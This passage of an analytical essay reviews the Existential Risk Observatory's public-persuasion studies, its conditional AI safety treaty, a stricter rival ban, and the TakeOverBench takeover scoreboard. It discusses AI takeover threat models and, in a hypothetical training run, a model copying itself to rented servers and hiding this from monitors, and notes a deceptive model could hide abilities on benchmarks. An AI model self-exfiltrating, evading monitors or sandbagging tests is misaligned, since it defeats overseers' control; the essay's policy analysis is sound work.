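Vasco Grilo, another reader, objected that the method counted only increases. If one participant's estimate of the risk rose slightly and another's fell sharply, the study recorded one success and one case of no effect. Otto replied that the full paper also gave average changes, which include decreases. The averages rose, so the effect is not just a result of counting only increases. Barten has since said, however, that many people give a number for AI's extinction risk, sometimes a high one, without seeing the risk at all. In the first study, the average estimate was 13.5% before participants had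 read or watched anything, although only about 8% had named AI unprompted.

Barten told donors that the conversion rate shows how many readers "newly connect AI to human extinction", but it also includes people who had already named AI and only moved it up their list. The effect was limited in 2022 because few people had named AI beforehand. Even if all of them had ranked it higher afterwards, at least 32 of the 40 points would still have come from people who had not mentioned it before. The problem would be much larger if the observatory repeated the study now, with a third of Americans naming AI from the start.

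*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same kind of design at Harvard, comparing 89 people's answers before and after the event. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, gave a short talk, and Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

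Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This is consistent with the observatory's hope that the argument works best on people who have not heard it before, but also with newcomers deferring to the last expert they heard. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to come and may have felt some pressure to report higher risks.

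A test by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, found a much smaller effect. Grace (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, described it as a casual survey of the American public. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary, about 570 people took part. Those who saw only arguments for the danger raised their estimates by 1.3% on average, against 6.8 points in the observatory's first study. When people also saw counterarguments, more lowered their estimates than raised them. The answers also depended on whether people used a text box, a slider or buttons.

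A good article may well persuade more people than a bare argument does, so the two results do not directly conflict. But newspaper readers eventually encounter opposing arguments too, and the observatory tested its items without any.

### Has it persuaded 1.8 million people?

About four years after founding the observatory, Barten estimated that its work had persuaded around 1.8 million people that AI is an existential risk. He calculated this by multiplying the number of people its articles and other items had reached by a lasting conversion rate of 22%, which implies an audience of about 8.2 million.

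The 22% is partly an assumption. The observatory's participants answered the second set of questions straight after the item, so nobody knows how many of them still named AI a month later. Otto assumed, based on earlier research by others, that about half of such effects last, so the observatory halved its measured rates.

The size of the audience is even less certain. Barten said he based the estimate mostly on circulation figures and that it may be too high. Someone who saw three of the observatory's articles could also be counted three times.

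To compare the observatory with video channels, Barten assumed that people spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one, and arrived at 254 minutes of attention per dollar. These assumptions are sensible for ordinary readers, but most people can read only about 240 words in 57 seconds. The observatory measured its conversion rate on people it had recruited to read or watch the item, so the rate should not apply in full to someone who reads only the opening.

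If one in ten of the supposed audience read an article properly, the same method would give 180,000 people instead of 1.8 million, which would still be a lot for a small foundation. Either number is tiny compared with the change in the United States, where unprompted awareness rose by 27 percentage points and 1.8 million people are less than 1% of adults.

### Is extinction the right message?

Other researchers have run several studies on whether talking about extinction is a good way to persuade people. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. This suggests that a short text can change views on both risk and policy, at least briefly.

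Critics in the Netherlands had objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found no such effect on the public. The study does not show whether ministers and editors, who have limited time and space, drop one subject to make room for the other.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who share the observatory's aims, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction do not move people to act. They give three psychological reasons: people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

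One survey showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes. Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, so some theme has to come last even if all six would move them. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks. Later figures from YouGov and the observatory make that claim hard to defend, at least among liberals. Still, theirs is the only one of these studies that asked directly what would make people take political action, a question the observatory's surveys barely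 cover.

Their alternative also has a problem. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Those who did contact a politician might ask for retraining schemes or limits on automation at work, neither of which would stop a company from training a model that people could not control.

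## What does it want governments to do, and who would decide when to pause?

In 2022 the observatory asked the Dutch government for modest measures, such as more AI safety research. By 2025 it wanted the United States and China to sign a treaty that would let public institutes halt a training run. Its view of when to halt training also changed a good deal.

In July 2023 Barten and Meindertsma wanted governments to halt AI development immediately at the level of GPT-4. Under their proposal, regulators would identify banned models by the computing power needed to train them, and would adjust the limit as algorithms improved. The United States and Britain could start alone, and a treaty could follow at Britain's summit that autumn. The summit produced a declaration but no pause. Regulators would decide when development could resume, and would allow it only once they were convinced that a particular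 model would not risk a takeover.

By May 2024 Barten had moved his proposed halt to the point where AI is close to being able to take over. Until then, he wanted governments to license developers, test models, track AI hardware, make labs liable for more of the harm they cause and keep copyrighted material out of training. The copyright rule has no obvious link to extinction, though it would make training harder and might win allies among writers.

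The treaty he proposed in TIME that November builds on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had recommended in the journal Science. These are promises to take a particular precaution if tests find a particular dangerous capability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Several AI companies already had such policies, but they wrote the policies and ran the tests themselves, and could change their minds. Under the treaty, governments would make the promises to one another, and people who do not sell the model would run the tests.

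A conditional treaty lets governments agree on what to do without first agreeing on how near the danger is. In a London Futurists podcast, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), Barten said that even as king of the world he would find it hard to pause AI immediately, because it was probably not dangerous enough yet and had large economic benefits. He also thought that people who doubt AI will ever become capable enough to trigger a pause have no rational reason to refuse to sign, since they expect the condition never to be met. But a sceptical government could have reasons to refuse, since it would still have to let inspectors in and pay for audits, and it might worry that nervous officials would stop a harmless model.

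### What the treaty would require

In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed other proposals and listed the provisions they wanted in a treaty. Ideally, the treaty would cover companies and governments, and both military and civilian models.

The proposal starts with a compute threshold. A model trained with more computation than this falls under special rules. Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Scholefield and colleagues leave the number to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Other proposals for international agreements set the first threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. European law uses 10^25, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26.

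Above the threshold, the treaty would work like this:

1. Companies that rent out computing power check who their customers are and report how much they use.
2. Accredited private auditors examine whether the developer can protect the model from thieves, has proper procedures for managing risk and takes safety seriously.
3. An AI safety institute or another public body tests the model at intervals during training, with some access to its inner workings as well as its answers.
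4. The institutes may also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level.
5. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the government concerned must make sure that development pauses. The reason may be loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use.

Scholefield and colleagues would give the institutes "authority to pause development", but states would be ultimately responsible for enforcing a pause. A government that ignored an institute's finding would break the treaty, but the training would continue. Some rival plans would let a joint international laboratory build models that nobody else may build, but this treaty has no such exemption.

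Each country would need to know that the others had really paused. The most feasible checks use customs and financial records to track chip sales. Satellites and data on electricity use can help find data centres, which inspectors can then visit. Devices built into the chips could reveal what the chips are doing, but these need more research. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections, since countries would be more suspicious of a rival's inspectors.

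They think the most promising incentives for countries to join are trade and a share in the benefits of AI. Members might, for instance, restrict trade in AI products with countries that do not meet the agreed standards. But the provisions they list include neither incentive, so a country without a leading AI company would take on duties with no guaranteed reward.

### One training run

Suppose the institutes have set the threshold at 10^26 operations and an American company plans to use three times as many. The company rents its chips, so the cloud provider reports the job to the American authorities. If the company owned the chips, the authorities would have to rely on sales records or power use. Private auditors approve the company's security and management.

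A quarter of the way through training, the American institute tests the unfinished model and finds nothing alarming. Halfway through, it finds that the model can copy itself to rented servers and hide this from the people monitoring it. The company submits a safety case arguing that its safeguards would prevent this outside the test. The institute is not persuaded and declares the risk unacceptable. The US government orders the company to stop, and China watches the data centre's power consumption or asks for an inspection.

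That case is easy because the test gave a clear answer. Under the treaty, the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, but they must call a pause when they "determine" that it isn't. Most of the time they may not know whether it is. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If doubt is enough for a pause, the institutes might have to stop almost every leading model. But if they must prove danger, a developer can carry on until they do, and by then the dangerous model may exist.

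Researchers disagree about which side should carry this burden. Luca Righetti has proposed tests hard enough that politicians would be convinced of the danger if a model passed them, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps novices make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove safety, as in other high-risk industries, though they accept that nobody can yet do this fully. The treaty is closer to Miotti and Wasil's position but doesn't settle the matter.

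There is also no rule for disagreements between institutes. Secrecy may limit each institute to models made in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. In this example, China would depend on an American agency's judgement of an American company. The provisions also don't set the length of a pause or the conditions for ending it. On the podcast, Barten tied the halt to alignment not being "conclusively solved", which would make a long pause likely.

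### A ban instead of a condition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much stricter plan in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid large training runs even if no one had found a dangerous capability.

| | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
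|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | Institutes find a model's risk unacceptable | Training would take more than 10^24 operations |
| Smaller models | Free below a threshold still to be set | Approval and monitoring from 10^22, free below that |
| Who is in charge | A network of institutes, with states as enforcers | A council, at first the United States and China |
| Research | No ban | Ban on work towards superintelligence or against verification |
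| Chips | Reporting and tracking | Governments also locate existing chips and monitor every large cluster |
| Duration | Not laid down | Until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly decades |

A fixed numerical limit is far easier to check than a judgement about risk. This limit is also very strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, took about four times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale.

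Scher and colleagues give several reasons for not waiting. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Before a dangerous model exists, governments only need to control training, but afterwards they have to control every computer that can run it. Chips also spread and become harder to find over time.

They want to restrict research because better algorithms would make any fixed limit on computation ineffective. By their estimate, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a training run of 10^24 operations could therefore produce the same ability as one of about 8 × 10^25 today. The institutes in the observatory's treaty could keep lowering their threshold, but at that rate they would eventually be regulating ordinary computers.

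Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI and America's lead, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. If AI turns out to be controllable, the world will have accepted these losses and risks for nothing. The observatory's treaty avoids most of them and requires less of governments now, but the institutes might miss the warning signs, or see them and be unable to stop the company in time.

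Other campaigners want to go further than Barten. PauseAI still calls for a global pause, and *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a prohibition. Barten's version would be better if the institutes could recognise danger reliably. They can't yet, so the case for a stricter limit is much stronger than its political prospects.

### Can the institutes recognise the moment?

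The proposal's largest gap, which Barten has conceded, is that it doesn't say when to pause. A reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the forum's copy of his TIME article, called its original title clickbait because it announced a solution, while the article left the crucial details to the institutes. Barten changed the title and agreed that others must fill in "the crucial question of when to pause". There is a decent case for leaving this open, since governments give a central bank its powers without knowing next year's interest rate. But a central bank has an inflation target and regular price figures, and the institutes would have nothing comparable.

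He gave one example of a limit, saying labs could continue if they showed that a model's risk of loss of control was below 0.002% a year, which he described as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. The American nuclear target that Scholefield and colleagues cite is five times higher, at one in 10,000 a year, and it concerns damage to a reactor's core, which might not kill anyone. A limit on each model also doesn't cap the total risk. Fifty models at 0.002%, if their risks were independent, would have a combined risk of about 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has such figures for AI.

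The compute threshold relies on a link between computation and ability that is only an observed pattern and can shift suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability about sevenfold. After another advance of that size, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could match one that takes more than 10^26 today. It would not be audited under a threshold set at the level of Biden's order.

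The computing power a model gets while running also matters. AISI, the British institute, tested models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model succeeded until the testers let it process at least 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. An institute with a tight budget could therefore stop a test too early and wrongly declare a model harmless.

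Scholefield and colleagues anticipated part of this. They call the threshold an "initial filter" and would let the institutes lower it or add other measures, which answers the objection to any particular number. But the institutes must then already have some idea of which smaller models are dangerous, although the filter was supposed to be how they chose which models to examine.

Barten trusts the institutes because they are public and so independent of most AI companies, but they aren't independent of their governments. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre still had to test models for national security risks, but the Commerce Department also told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. A government that signed the treaty could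 change such instructions, but a later government could reverse the change.

### Washington and Beijing

The observatory's treaty and its stricter rival can each work only if both the United States and China take part. In May 2025, after the two countries had unexpectedly cut their tariffs on each other, Barten argued in *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, published in the South China Morning Post, that Trump and Xi should use the opportunity to negotiate one. Each government might want to regulate AI but fear giving the other an advantage, and a treaty would address that fear by binding both. Under this proposal, China would join the network of institutes, which had left it out, and joint rules on computing power would replace America's one-sided controls on chips.

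His hope of linking AI to trade was plausible. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May 2026 to set up government talks on AI, after a two-year freeze. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ranked the agreement with trade and investment among the summit's main achievements.

Barten was therefore right that the two governments might talk, but agreeing to hold talks is much less than agreeing to a compute threshold, shared tests or a duty to stop training.

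American experts disagree about how much cooperation with China to attempt. Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejected a grand bargain as neither realistic nor desirable but favoured narrow talks on extreme risks. It noted that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for such risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. This is encouraging for the treaty, because China has no official AI safety institute, and Shanghai AI Lab is one of five organisations doing similar work there. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, preferred a modest exchange of technical practices to anything like arms control. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came closest to Barten's position by calling for the two governments to discuss the pace of development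 at talks planned for that September.

Thorbecke (2026) suggested in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that American companies feel the strongest pressure from one another. If so, the US government could relieve much of it with domestic rules, without waiting for China.

### A scoreboard for takeover

TakeOverBench.com, a website that PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched in January 2026, could give policymakers some of the evidence that the treaty lacks. It starts from nine dangerous capabilities that Toby Shevlane and colleagues described in 2023, such as cyberattack, persuasion, long-term planning and self-proliferation (an AI's ability to spread copies of itself). The team matched these capabilities with existing benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and then linked the capabilities to four takeover scenarios, including one in which an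 AI uses weapons of mass destruction.

On most of the tests, a score of 100% means a perfect result, not that a takeover is about to happen. A model that answers every chemistry question may still be unable to make a weapon. For long-term planning, the team had to choose what counted as 100%. It first chose tasks that take a human expert eight hours and that a model completes half the time. A reader objected that METR, the organisation behind that test, had used 40 hours as a provisional warning level, and within days the team raised the top of the scale to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5's later score of 12% means tasks of just under five hours, and would have been 60% on the old scale.

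The founders of TakeOverBench admit that nobody knows where the red lines are. In *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, they claim only that such a scenario becomes possible once AI has the necessary capabilities. No score on the site marks the point at which an AI has those capabilities, so an institute could not use the scores to order a pause.

Many of the scores were also old. In April 2026, TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* listed a score of 68% for self-proliferation, from a model that had been in the table for 13 months. The scores for chemical weapons and persuasion were equally old. TakeOverBench had no benchmark for deception, although a deceptive model might hide its abilities on the other benchmarks.

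When the launch announcement by PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory appeared on LessWrong, a reader worried that careless companies would treat the scores as targets. Barten replied that companies have little commercial reason to train models to make bioweapons, and that they already compete on the tests with commercial value. The site creates no new tests, so it gives them little they didn't already have. This is a good defence of the website, but it is less reassuring about the trigger for a pause, because skill at AI research and long projects is worth a great deal of money and is also what an AI would need to improve itself and escape control.

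### Which catastrophe?

A trigger also depends on a threat model, a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*, Barten complained that researchers often talk past each other because they have different threat models in mind. Some expect an AI to improve itself rapidly and seize power, while others fear gradual disempowerment, in which people hand one function after another to AI until they no longer control their society.

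The observatory is reviewing these accounts with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, hoping to bring researchers closer to a consensus. They registered the method for the review, *Solving the Right Problem*, in advance and asked experts to suggest missing documents. In May 2026 the team was still collecting documents and had no findings to report. Barten had already taken a side in a 2024 LessWrong post, published under the username otto.barten, which argued that *What Failure Looks Like*, a well-known threat model by the researcher Paul Christiano, does not describe an existential risk.

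The answer matters for the treaty because its institutes would judge one model at a time. That could work against a single system that is about to escape control, but it would do little about gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose control through the combined use of all the models even if each one passed its audit. In Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, Barten acknowledged that the treaty does not cover this danger, mass unemployment or extreme inequality, and suggested that a broader framework convention might deal with them later.
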